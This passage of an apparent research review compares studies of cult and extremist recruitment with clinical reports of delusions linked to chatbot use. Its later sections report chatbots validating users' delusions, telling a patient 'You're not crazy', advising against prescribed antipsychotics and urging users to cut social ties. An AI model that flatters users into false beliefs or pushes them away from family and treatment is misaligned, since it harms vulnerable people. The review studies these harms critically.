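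Snow and Phillips kept two of the seven conditions, affectionate bonds and intensive contact. Each newcomer to the Buddhist movement had a Junior Group Leader, usually their recruiter, who visited them at home, helped them chant and took them out recruiting. Members warned that a newcomer who lost this contact was likely to drift away. Strangers had recruited only two of the 15 most active members in Snow's local group.

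Their case against weak outside ties is less convincing. They count the 82% recruited by friends and relatives as evidence that converts were not isolated. But those friends and relatives already believed, and this report defines an outside tie as a relationship with an unbeliever. A woman who follows her only friend into a movement has no outside ties. Better evidence is that the movement taught members to blame themselves for their quarrels and to look after their relationships with unbelievers, who might convert one day. One woman said chanting had helped her get on with her roommate.

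Snow and Phillips suggest that the two groups differed because one was communal and the other was not. Joining the Unification Church usually meant moving in, so having a husband or a mother made joining harder. Members of the other group could chant at home after work. Snow and Phillips also suggest that outside ties matter less when the public regards a group as respectable, since relatives then have less reason to object. Using a chatbot is closer to chanting at home, because it requires no move and a family may see nothing to object to until they learn of the belief.

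The testimonies in the Buddhist study came from people who had joined and stayed, on average for 20 months, and the newspaper printed them partly to attract recruits. A few converts who lacked a condition are enough to show that it is unnecessary for conversion. But without data on people who didn't join, the study cannot show that a bond with a member predicts conversion, because friends may also have brought most of the visitors who came to one meeting and never returned.

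### Galanter's workshop guests

For *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), Galanter gave a battery of tests to people at different points in a 21-day sequence of Unification Church workshops, before it was clear who would join. Of every 100 guests, 71 left after the first two days, 20 dropped out later, and 9 joined.

People who stayed after the first weekend felt closer to the church and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Among those who stayed, eventual members and late dropouts accepted the church's teaching to the same degree and felt equally attached to it, but the eventual members had weaker personal ties outside it.

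This is the most useful comparison in the older literature because the late dropouts had heard the same lectures, met the same friendly people and found the message just as convincing, so neither the content nor the warmth can easily explain why the others joined. It also avoids much of the problem with the evidence on folie à deux, where clinicians recorded isolation after the delusion had taken hold. The newly married student in Lofland and Stark's account looks like one of Galanter's late dropouts, since he still half believed when he left and he left because of his wife. The equivalent study of chatbots would take heavy users who find a chatbot's claims equally convincing at an early stage, ask how many people each of them could show the claims to, and follow them over time.

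The groups compared are small, though. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) puts Galanter's sample at 104 potential converts, so the comparison is between roughly nine joiners and 21 late dropouts. Two or three unusually lonely people could change the average for a group of nine. Galanter also measured several things, which makes it more likely that one would differ by chance. Most of the sceptics had already left after the first weekend, so the remaining guests probably resembled one another in belief more than the original 104 did, which would make it harder for belief to predict anything further.

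Snow and Machalek (1983) criticise researchers for treating membership as a sign of conversion, since people can belong to the same group with very different degrees of commitment. In Galanter's study, the people who moved in and the people who went home believed equally at that point but differed in their outside ties. The study is therefore stronger evidence that weak outside ties predict acting on a belief than that they predict acquiring it. The late dropouts may have given up the belief later, which would make sense because they had returned to people who could argue with them, although the student took months to do so.

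Some later studies that followed recruits over time were even smaller. In Smith and Stewart's *Becoming Believers*, a researcher joined five new members of a spiritualist group and attended everything the group did for 18 months. This gave a close view of how their thinking changed, but five people are too few to show who is likely to convert.

### Ninety per cent said no

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, conducted the largest study of this kind. The Unification Church had approached her because it was unhappy with what another sociologist was about to say about it. She spent two years negotiating her terms, which included independent funding and a list of all the British members so she could choose interviewees at random. She tracked more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join,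 and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years.

These figures became central to the argument over brainwashing. In the mid-1970s, anxious parents were hearing that the church's techniques were almost impossible to resist or reverse. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the group. Barker concluded that the techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Her figures also explained why Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies by her count, when the public imagined tens of thousands. About a hundred people joined from one year's workshops, but members left almost as fast.

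Michael Langone, a psychologist and critic of such groups, and other defenders of the idea of mind control interpreted the same data differently. Just under 4% of the workshop guests were still members in 1981, which they found remarkable after so brief an exposure. They compared this with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where about 1% of the audience came forward at the end and then went home to their jobs and families. They said that no serious advocate of mind control had ever claimed it worked on everyone, and that a low success rate showed only that the outcome depended on the person as well as the method.

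They are right that a 90% refusal rate does not rule out powerful influence over the other 10%. But the Graham comparison is poor. Many people in his audiences were presumably Christians already and had no need to come forward, whereas Barker's guests had agreed to spend days with a group of strangers. Neither side knew how many similar people would have joined a demanding group without the workshop, which is the figure needed to measure its effect.

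The brainwashing account also makes few clear predictions. Singer, in *The Process of Brainwashing, Psychological Coercion, and Thought Reform*, describes interlocking factors that produce deep changes in attitude "either quickly or slowly, depending on the situation and the subject". That is plausible, but it would fit equally well whether a group kept 4% of its guests or 60%. Barker's figures are, however, decisive evidence against the stronger claim made to parents in the 1970s.

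The two sides also studied different people. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, found that psychologists and psychiatrists were more likely to accept brainwashing and sociologists to reject it, with exceptions on both sides. Supporters of the theory had rarely studied current members. They relied mainly on former members, particularly deprogrammed ones, who consistently gave harsher accounts than people who had left on their own. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, objected that critics of the groups treated hostile former members as completely reliable while dismissing contented members as deluded or insincere. He also objected to calling it coercion whenever a group recruits vulnerable people. Relying on contented members can mislead too, since they may not notice what a group is doing to them. Barker's count of who came and who stayed avoids both problems because it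 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the group.

Her data also show that a strong predictor can still be wrong most of the time. The group had fewer than 150 members in Britain, so a person picked at random had perhaps a three in a million chance of being one. About one in ten workshop guests joined. Attendance therefore raised the odds enormously, but predicting that a particular guest would join would still have been wrong about nine times out of ten.

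### Recruitment by message

All these recruits met their recruiters in person. Lofland and Stark even assumed that they had to, since they defined intensive interaction as daily or hourly access to members and thought this implied living nearby. J. M. Berger, who studies extremism, described a case where it did not. His *Tailored Online Interventions* (2015) sets out how supporters of Islamic State recruited people over social media, in five steps:

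- Discovery: a supporter finds a potential recruit, or a curious person finds the supporters.
- A small community: supporters surround the newcomer with attention and are available at almost any hour.
- Isolation: they encourage the newcomer to cut ties with family, friends and the local mosque.
- Private channels: they move the conversation to direct messages or encrypted apps.
- Action: they work out what the person is most likely to do, such as travelling to Syria or carrying out an attack at home, and encourage it.

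The recruitment Berger describes closely resembles Lofland's sequence, although it required no farm or food. Attention still comes first and large commitments last. Recruiters isolate people through written messages, so a reader of those messages could in principle see it. Berger's account therefore gives some reason to think that bonds, constant contact and pressure on outside ties can all work through text.

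Like Lofland's sequence, it describes what recruiters did and gives no success rate. The recruiters also had a goal and chose their targets, while a chatbot replies to whoever opens it. Researchers who read only public posts lose track of the recruitment at the fourth step, just as the conversation becomes most serious, whereas a complete chatbot log includes the whole conversation.

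## What former members report about control and isolation

Studies of recruitment mostly stop soon after people join, so researchers depend largely on former members to learn what happens over the following years. Psychologists now use lists of tactics that grew out of these accounts.

### Three lists of tactics

In the 1950s the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had gone through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme for remaking the beliefs of prisoners and intellectuals. In 1961 he published eight criteria for recognising a thought-reform setting.

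| Lifton's criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear and whom they talk to |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events so that they seem spontaneous or fated |
| Demand for purity | Members must strive for a perfection that nobody reaches |
| Cult of confession | Members must disclose their faults to the group |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond question |
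| Loading the language | Stock phrases cut thinking short |
| Doctrine over person | If experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience is wrong |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides whose life has value |

Some of Lifton's interviewees had been in prison, where force backed the persuasion. Critics of new religions later applied his criteria to groups whose members could walk out. Steven Hassan (2021), in *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, says that learning about Lifton's criteria helped him decide to leave the Unification Church in 1976. He later developed his own model, BITE, which stands for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Behaviour, thought and emotion come from cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people try to keep the three consistent, so changing one puts pressure on the others. Hassan added information, drawing on his own membership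 and on years of interviews with former members. A group need not use every tactic in the model, but Freedom of Mind's *BITE model* (2023), a summary from Hassan's organisation, describes some as universal, including deception, teaching members to distrust critics, and making them afraid to question or leave.

In *Group psychological abuse*, Rodríguez-Carballeira, Saldaña and colleagues (2015) collected tactics from earlier studies and sorted them into 26 strategies under six headings: isolation, control of information, control over personal life, emotional abuse, indoctrination, and the imposition of a single authority. They defined each strategy only by what the group does, whereas earlier lists had often included the effect on the member. This makes the strategies easier to look for in a written record. However, their definition of group psychological abuse also requires the aim of making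 the member submit. A chatbot that nobody designed for that purpose would fall outside the definition, even if its messages matched several of the strategies.

Thirty-one experts then reviewed the list and divided 100 points among the six headings according to how much damage each could do. On average, they gave emotional abuse 21.7 points, isolation 19.2 and the imposition of authority 12.4, the lowest score. About three quarters of the panel worked professionally with people who had experienced such abuse. Their approval is good evidence that the list matches what former members tell counsellors, but not of how often groups do these things. The overlap between the three lists isn't independent confirmation either, because Hassan had learned Lifton's criteria before he wrote his own, and the Spanish team drew on Hassan.

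### How isolation raises the cost of doubt

In the Spanish taxonomy, isolation means separating a member from family, friends, work or studies, and home. Strategies listed under other headings can also isolate members. Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues say that groups combine strategies in varying orders, so the sequence below is only one possibility.

A group can cut a member's contact with outsiders without forbidding anything. A student moves in with other members, drops a course and visits her parents less often. If she still talks to her sister, she can mention a doubt with little risk. Once they have stopped talking, she has to raise it with people who believe the group's claims and may think less of her for doubting them.

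The group can also discredit the outsiders a member still sees. The Unification Church taught Hassan that its founder and his wife were his True Parents, and that his own mother and father were only his "physical parents" and products of Satan. A member who accepts this can go home for dinner and still be isolated, because he already believes that his father's objections come from Satan and that agreeing with them would mean taking Satan's side.

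Keeping members busy leaves them less time to think. Hassan says that he worked 18 to 21 hours a day without pay, left college and gave the group the money in his bank account. Such sacrifices also make it harder for a member to change his mind, because he would have to admit that they were wasted. Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues (2026), in *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, describe a "procrastination of disobedience", in which each demand is only slightly larger than the last and refusing always seems harder than complying once more. They add that people who voice doubts tend to leave early. Anyone who begins to doubt later is therefore surrounded by people who seem to have no doubts.

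Eventually the group may be a member's only source of comfort as well as information. The Spanish taxonomy includes both blaming members and forgiving them. A member who feels guilty for doubting can get relief only from the people who told her that doubt was wrong. If she left, she would lose their company, and perhaps her home and job. Hassan says the fear of losing family and work is legitimate, and he distinguishes it from the phobias that groups instil, such as the belief that anyone who leaves will meet a terrible fate.

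Hassan's own departure shows how quickly a member can stop believing. Short of sleep, he crashed a fundraising van into a truck and needed ankle surgery. While recovering, he got permission to visit his sister. His father was there and begged him to listen to some former members. Hassan agreed, wanting to prove that nobody had brainwashed him, and on the fifth day he concluded that Moon was a liar. The visit gave him rest, time with his family and new information at once, so we can't tell which changed his mind. The former members were also trying to persuade him. Still, his story fits Galanter's finding that workshop guests with stronger outside ties were less likely to join.

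Some of this could happen with a chatbot without anyone intending it. A man who talks to one until four in the morning is filling his own time, and it may become his main source of comfort simply because it is always available. But to discredit his sister, the chatbot would have to write something that undermines his trust in her.

### Turning the accounts into questionnaires

Psychologists have built several questionnaires from these lists. They usually analyse the answers with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Each group, or factor, may reflect something the questions have in common.

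Chambers, Langone and colleagues asked former members to rate 112 statements about their groups, and kept 28 of the statements (*The Group Psychological Abuse Scale*, 1994). Almendros, Carrobles and colleagues tested a Spanish version of the scale (*Fiabilidad Test-Retest y Validez Diagnóstica*, 2012). Saldaña, Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues used a Spanish taxonomy to write 31 new items about what had happened to the respondent personally (*Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale*, 2017). Hassan tested the BITE model with 132 items.

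| Questionnaire | Main sample | Factors | Comparison with ordinary groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Psychological Abuse Scale | 308 former members of 101 groups | Four, explaining 29.4% of the variation in answers | None |
| Spanish version of that scale | 101 former members of 27 groups | Three | 38 former members of ordinary groups, plus 70 more, mostly students |
| Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale | 138 former members of 66 groups | One, explaining 45.7% | None |
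| BITE survey | 1,044 people, 83% of them former members | One, explaining 35.1% | None reported |

Hassan began with four kinds of control and found one factor, which he named authoritarian control. People who said that their group used love bombing also tended to say that it made them feel chosen, punished critical questions and discouraged friendships with outsiders. Groups that use one of these tactics may usually use the rest. But former members who are angry with their group may also rate it badly on everything, which would produce a single factor too. Hassan treats the remaining 65% of the variation as mostly noise, which seems too quick because the next two components together accounted for almost 12%.

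The scale by Saldaña and colleagues also has a single factor, but some tactics were much more common than others. On a range from 0 to 4, the imposition of authority averaged 3.78 and isolation 2.51, the lowest of the six headings. The experts' ranking for severity was nearly the reverse. Isolation was still common, but many people who felt controlled by a group had kept some outside ties, so a warning system triggered only by complete isolation would miss them.

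The most direct test of whether the questionnaires can tell high-control groups from others used the Spanish version. Almendros and colleagues found that a cut-off of 81 points, on a scale from 28 to 140, identified 93 of the 101 former members of manipulative groups and wrongly flagged none of the 38 people from ordinary ones. With only 38 people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. A more serious problem is that the participants themselves had decided which kind of group they had belonged to, so the test shows that people who call their group manipulative also report manipulation on a questionnaire. One item, that the group uses mind control without its members' conscious consent, is nearly the same judgment.

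Chambers and colleagues report a comparison that avoids part of this problem. For a master's thesis, Adams gave the scale to former members of the Cincinnati Church of Christ, which many people describe as a cult, and former members of InterVarsity Christian Fellowship, a mainstream campus organisation. The first group scored much higher on all four factors. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the scale would work on a group whose reputation nobody knew.

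### The same tactics in police files

González, Moyano and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of Psychological Manipulation in the Process of Violent Radicalization*, looked for similar tactics without using a questionnaire. They studied the cell that carried out the August 2017 attacks in Barcelona and Cambrils, which killed 16 people. Abdelbaki Es Satty, an imam in the Catalan town of Ripoll, had brought together nine young people, including four pairs of siblings. Most of the cell was dead, so the researchers used a 43-page court order and a 101-page police report. They adapted an interview designed for former cult members, and a coder marked every passage that matched one of 14 techniques.

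Cognitive control, which includes keeping members busy, strengthening their identification with the group and discouraging critical thought, accounted for 66% of all the codes assigned. Another 19% concerned control of the members' surroundings, 14% emotional control and 1% practices such as chanting. Three members had stopped playing football and going out with their old friends. In the months before the attacks, the cell met two or three times a week. When one member hesitated over the preparations, his brother told him that this was the devil. Recruits in the Unification Church heard the same explanation for their doubts, but in the cell it came from another recruit rather than the leader.

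The members were only partly isolated. All had internet access on phones or other devices, and a witness saw two of them at a sports ground four days before the attacks. Es Satty influenced what they watched, such as by passing round a tablet loaded with propaganda, but he did not cut them off from other sources. Isolation made up only about 5% of the codes, which agrees with its low ranking in the questionnaire by Saldaña and colleagues. Es Satty died in an accidental explosion before the attacks, and the others went ahead without him.

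The percentages depend as much on what the documents record as on what happened in the cell. Police officers preparing a terrorism case record meetings, propaganda and research into explosives, all of which count as cognitive control in this scheme. They have less reason to record whether the imam was kind to a lonely teenager. Some of the indicators are also so broad that they would fit a good football team, such as "high participation and involvement in the activities", a shared jargon and a strong group identity. González and colleagues did not code such a team for comparison. The second coder reviewed passages that the first had already labelled, so their agreement was not independent.

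Despite these faults, the method is close to what a study of chat logs would need. The coders applied written definitions to an existing record and did not have to ask anyone to recall how they had felt.

### Who answers, and what they remember

Most people who fill in these questionnaires have been in touch with critics of the groups. Chambers and colleagues recruited mainly through two organisations that warned about cults, though 37% of the respondents had little or no contact with either. Saldaña and colleagues recruited about two thirds of their respondents through similar organisations. Hassan advertised his survey on his own websites and social media, and in online forums for former Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses and Scientologists.

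The way researchers find former members can greatly affect the results. Langone (2005) compared his own survey with one published in 1986, which had also relied on former members passing the questionnaire on to others. About 70% of respondents to the earlier survey had been through deprogramming and 44% came from the Unification Church (the "Moonies"), compared with 13% and 5% in his own. Langone thinks the large number of former Moonies led parents and professionals in the 1980s to assume that all cults recruited as the Moonies did. When people from other groups began to seek help, many had left on their own and described nothing like the Moonies' farm in California.

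Saldaña and colleagues found no significant difference in reported abuse between people who had contacted cult-awareness organisations and people who had not, or between people who had left their groups in different ways. This is some evidence against the idea that critics teach former members to exaggerate, because we would then expect people who had contacted those organisations to report more abuse. But everyone in the sample already considered their former group abusive or overly controlling, so the comparison leaves out people who left on good terms or who look back on a harmless phase.

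These respondents had left an average of 12 years earlier, so their memories may also be unreliable. It is some reassurance that when 50 people retook the Spanish test, more than 15 months later on average, most scored about the same. The exception was 12 people who had thought a great deal about their experience in the meantime, whose average rose from 108.7 to 114.5. Almendros and colleagues suggest that reflection helped them recognise tactics that had been too subtle to notice. That may be right, but their scores would also have risen if they had read about such groups and reinterpreted ordinary memories to fit.

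*Cult experience* (1997) points to a similar change among 61 former members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American religious movement. They recalled that the church had not seemed abusive before they got involved, but they now rated it as more abusive. Perhaps they only learned what it was like from inside. If so, newcomers' impressions are a poor early warning, and the same may be true of chatbot users who are asked in the first week whether anything feels wrong. A saved chat preserves the wording of those early messages even if the user later sees them differently.

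### Why a description of control is not a prediction

Like the Victorian inquiry's questionnaire, these surveys leave out people who met the same tactics but didn't join. Even the number of people involved in abusive groups is uncertain. The most recent estimate Tinelli and colleagues could find was nearly 20 years old, and it put the figure for North America at over 2.5 million. Hassan's large sample is particularly unsuited to predicting who will join, because 71% of his respondents grew up in their group and 59% had entered it by the age of four. People who grew up in a group can describe what control is like, but not how an adult comes to accept a strange belief.

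The scales have also been poor predictors of how people fare afterwards. Among the 127 people who completed the relevant part of the survey by Saldaña and colleagues, the amount of abuse reported was almost unrelated to current psychological distress (a correlation of −0.06, where 0 means none). This does not show that the abuse was harmless, because the respondents were considerably more distressed than the general population. Nearly all of them reported a lot of abuse, which makes any effect of the amount hard to detect, and many had had years to recover.

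Some items could not be used as predictors even with perfect data, because they measure the outcome itself. For example, the Group Psychological Abuse Scale has an item about leaving the group meaning eternal damnation. That threat frightens only someone who has accepted the group's teaching, so a high score shows that the person already believes. Believing that the leader is divine has the same problem. Love bombing and discouraging contact with friends are better candidates, since both can happen to a newcomer who does not yet believe the group's teaching.

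## Clinical cases of delusions linked to chatbots

Most of the clinical evidence on delusions linked to chatbots dates from 2025 and 2026. It consists of two searches of psychiatric records, a few case reports, and interviews and surveys of people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. Journalists usually call the condition "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. The name may also be too broad, because *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports that patients typically have delusions rather than other symptoms of psychosis.

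### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center published the larger of the two record searches in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News, clinicians there had seen a rise in patients with delusions about AI. *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Lishchuk, 2026), a report for the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes the method. The researchers searched for AI-related words in the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care since December 2022, and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. That left 73 people, whom they divided into three groups.

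| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis: chatbot use made the symptoms worse | 28 | 61% |
| AI-themed delusions, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 18% |

The first two groups are the most useful to compare because AI was involved in the illness in both. The patients with AI psychosis were about twice as likely to be in a first episode. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers", which would make a chatbot attractive to them.

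Age could also explain some of the difference. The patients with AI psychosis were significantly younger, psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and young people probably use chatbots more. Another possible explanation is what doctors ask. A psychiatrist who meets a 22-year-old in a first episode will usually ask at length about the patient's life, but may not ask a man on his sixth admission whether he uses ChatGPT. If he has delusions about AI and uses ChatGPT, but nobody records the use, he ends up in the second group. The samples are also small. The results, 17 of 28 patients in one group and 8 of 28 in the other, are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 8 to 57 percentage points.

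Everyone in the comparison was already psychotic, so it suggests which psychotic patients are most likely to have a harmful experience with a chatbot, but it can't show whether using one makes psychosis more likely. To show that, the researchers would have needed a group of chatbot users who stayed well. The 17 neutral users can't serve as that group. They were psychotic too, and the researchers put them in a separate group because the chatbot had done them no apparent harm.

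The researchers also judged the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of AI psychosis. They called it an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), meaning that it worsened existing symptoms by reinforcing distorted ideas. It was the object of the delusion in six cases. It was a catalyst in only three, where it set off new symptoms in previously healthy people, and a co-author in one, where it developed a harmful story with the patient.

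Most of these patients were in a first episode and most already had symptoms, which is possible because psychosis often builds up for weeks or months before anyone sees a doctor. The raters labelled all but ten of the 28 cases amplifier, so at least seven of the 17 first-episode patients must have had symptoms that the chatbot then made worse. This finding fits Sheffield's explanation, but it depends on a rating scale that nobody has validated clinically. To tell an amplifier from a catalyst, the raters had to know whether the symptoms came before the harmful chats, and hospital notes are often vague about this.

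Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became known for sycophancy. About 57% of the study period fell after that date, so 16 cases would have come after it if they had been spread evenly. The model may explain some of the excess, but chatbot use was growing at the same time, and doctors were hearing more about AI psychosis. ChatGPT also appears by name in the records of only 54% of the cases.

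### What a search of records can miss

The 28 patients were 0.013% of those who received mental health care at Vanderbilt, or about one in 7,700. This isn't the risk of using a chatbot, because the total includes people who never used one. The search probably also missed cases. A keyword search finds only what a clinician typed, and in 2023 few clinicians had any reason to ask about chatbots. The search also left out people who never sought care and people without a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, which would exclude someone like Allan Brooks, who has no reported diagnosis. The researchers could also have overcounted, for example by blaming a chatbot for symptoms that came from staying up all night.

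*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) describes a similar search in Denmark. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients. The notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, including 11 whose delusions it may have worsened.

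Eleven in 54,000 is about one in 4,900, which is fairly close to the Vanderbilt rate, although the definitions differ and a few more cases in either place would change the comparison. The Danish search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or Gemini. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the three researchers, thinks there are many more cases than they found, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Notes about potentially harmful use became more frequent over the period, but doctors asking about it more often could also explain the increase.

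Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes the opposite experience. The psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients at his Boston clinic after reading about AI psychosis in the news, "but the wave never came". This is one clinician's impression, but both searches also suggest that such cases make up a small part of psychiatric work.

### Two patients whose chats survive

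Hospital notes seldom include what the chatbot wrote, but *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on the chat logs of a 26-year-old woman, referred to as Ms. A. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She had no history of psychosis or mania, but she did have depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She later described a longstanding tendency towards "magical thinking".

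Ms. A began using GPT-4o after going without sleep while on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but in others she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. Over another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT replied that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that emerging "digital resurrection tools" could let her build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

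Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, and believed ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and had long conversations with it about a relationship. Three months later, having slept little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital and recovered on cariprazine.

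In the logs, Ms. A raised the idea of a digital brother herself. The chatbot rejected the strongest version of the idea, then gave her reasons to believe a weaker one. Anyone screening the conversation would have found accurate warnings as well as encouragement, but her conviction grew despite the warnings. The chatbot's reassurance that "You're not crazy" fits the pattern of dismissing counter-evidence, because her worry about her own state of mind was a good reason to stop. The other patterns are harder to find in the published extracts. The episode lasted only a few days, which left little time for the gradual commitments that religious recruits made over weeks or months.

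The cause of her psychosis is less clear. Pierre and colleagues list her mood disorder, the stimulant, the lack of sleep and the magical thinking as possible contributors. They also note that the second episode developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. By then she had been switched to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". This supports the view that the chatbot's part in her illness was coincidental. But she had stopped taking the antipsychotic, and a delusion may return more easily than it first forms, so the relapse doesn't show that she would have become ill the first time without the chatbot's replies.

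Pierre and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped her delusions form. They suggest two red flags: immersion in chatbot conversations at the expense of human company, and "deification", or treating the chatbot as a superhuman or godlike intelligence. Both describe the user more than the chatbot. Neither is among the six patterns, although immersion overlaps with weak outside ties.

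*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose psychosis had a more obvious cause. He had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. In the transcript, GPT-4o gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep properly and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it wrote in one reply that he might be "a prototype for what's next". When he asked why he was in hospital, it wrote that other people could easily mistake an experience like his for a mental health crisis.

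Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the illness. The transcript is stronger evidence that the chatbot interfered with treatment than that it caused the illness. In the emergency department the man refused the antipsychotic olanzapine and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him, and the transcript contains advice against olanzapine. He accepted the drug after admission. His care plan also barred him from using ChatGPT, but he was getting medication, sleep and therapy at the same time, so it is unclear how much the ban contributed to his recovery. The evidence that separation cures folie à deux has the same problem.

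### From practical use to withdrawal

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, asked nine people how their delusional spirals had started. Many first used a chatbot for practical tasks or creative work. The conversations then turned to emotional support, role-play or joint work on ambitious theories, and the chatbot's replies were strongly validating. Several participants came to believe the chatbot was sentient. Some acted on their beliefs by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents, while losing sleep or money and straining their relationships.

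*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), a poster on the same interviews, adds that participants rejected the concerns of people around them, including their families. One described the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity, uniqueness, and how I'm special". The interviews began in November 2025 with members of an online community for people who had been through such spirals, so participants may already have learned from one another what a spiral is supposed to look like.

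The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues found a similar "slippery slope" in 17 cases taken from news articles, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported. The slope is a plausible account of how these people's delusions developed. But many people first use a chatbot for work and later talk to it about their problems, and nearly all of them keep in touch with reality, so starting with practical use can't serve as a warning sign. The later steps might, especially believing that the chatbot is sentient and rejecting other people's concerns, but belief capture may already have happened by then.

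*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. About half came from the users themselves and the rest from relatives, partners, friends and others. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20%, while 16% of the reports mentioned work or education. These figures don't show that most users started with practical tasks and then moved on to other uses, though some may have.

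Pairs of clinicians read each report and judged that 102 described delusions. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones, whereas persecution is the most common theme in the older literature on shared delusions. Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why grandiose beliefs were so common. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 reports. The true share could well be higher, because the accounts were short and nobody systematically asked people what the chatbot had replied. The clinicians found delusions hard to identify. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

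Social isolation appeared in 57% of the reports. The rate works out at about 84% for reports from relatives and others, and 31% for those from users. People who are absorbed in a chatbot may not notice that they have withdrawn, or may not mind. But the form for relatives and others included a direct question about isolation, which must have prompted more mentions of it. The form also included a question about whether the person had called the AI conscious, and this was the most common theme among the delusions. The isolation rate and the frequency of this theme may both partly reflect the questions.

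Morrin and colleagues count isolation as an outcome, but it may also come earlier. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article by several of the same psychiatrists, includes withdrawal from human contact among the changes that may precede a serious crisis. A few news reports describe chatbots that encouraged withdrawal. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a man whom a chatbot advised to cut all his social ties, and a son whose parents a chatbot described as dangerous. These messages most resemble how high-control groups treat outsiders. Journalists choose striking cases, though, so the list can't show how often chatbots write such messages.

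In all these collections, people took part because they believed a chatbot had caused harm. The reports to the Human Line Project are also unverified, and its chief executive, Etienne Brisson, co-authored the paper. Morrin and colleagues therefore describe their results as an early signal rather than evidence of cause.

### Communities around shared personas

Almost everyone described so far became absorbed in a chatbot on their own, but some users have found each other. They believe they have awakened a persona in their chatbot, often one that talks about spirals, awakening and consciousness. They post its messages on Reddit and other forums, along with prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Adele Lopez collected examples in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong.

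These communities are the closest link between chatbots and group recruitment. A newcomer who tries one of the prompts can get a chatbot that confirms the belief and a forum of people who already hold it. Forum members could offer the kind of friendship that mattered so much in religious recruitment, and an audience for whatever the chatbot writes next.

The evidence is very thin and consists mainly of public posts, some written by chatbots. Readers often can't tell sincere believers from people enjoying a role-play. Nobody has counted the newcomers who tried a prompt and moved on, as Barker counted the workshop guests who didn't join. Nor has anyone shown whether members adopted their beliefs before or after they found the group. Few members, if any, have had a psychiatric examination. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that the "spiritual awakening" experiences some users report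 are not recognised as mental illness, although they can be destabilising.

### Does technology supply only the content?

People with psychosis have long built delusions out of the technology around them, such as the belief that the television or radio was sending them personal messages. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* cites a recent group of patients who felt that their phones or social media were reading their thoughts or choosing posts to harass them. On this view, someone who becomes psychotic in 2026 will often have delusions about AI because everyone is talking about it, and would have had delusions about something else in 1960.

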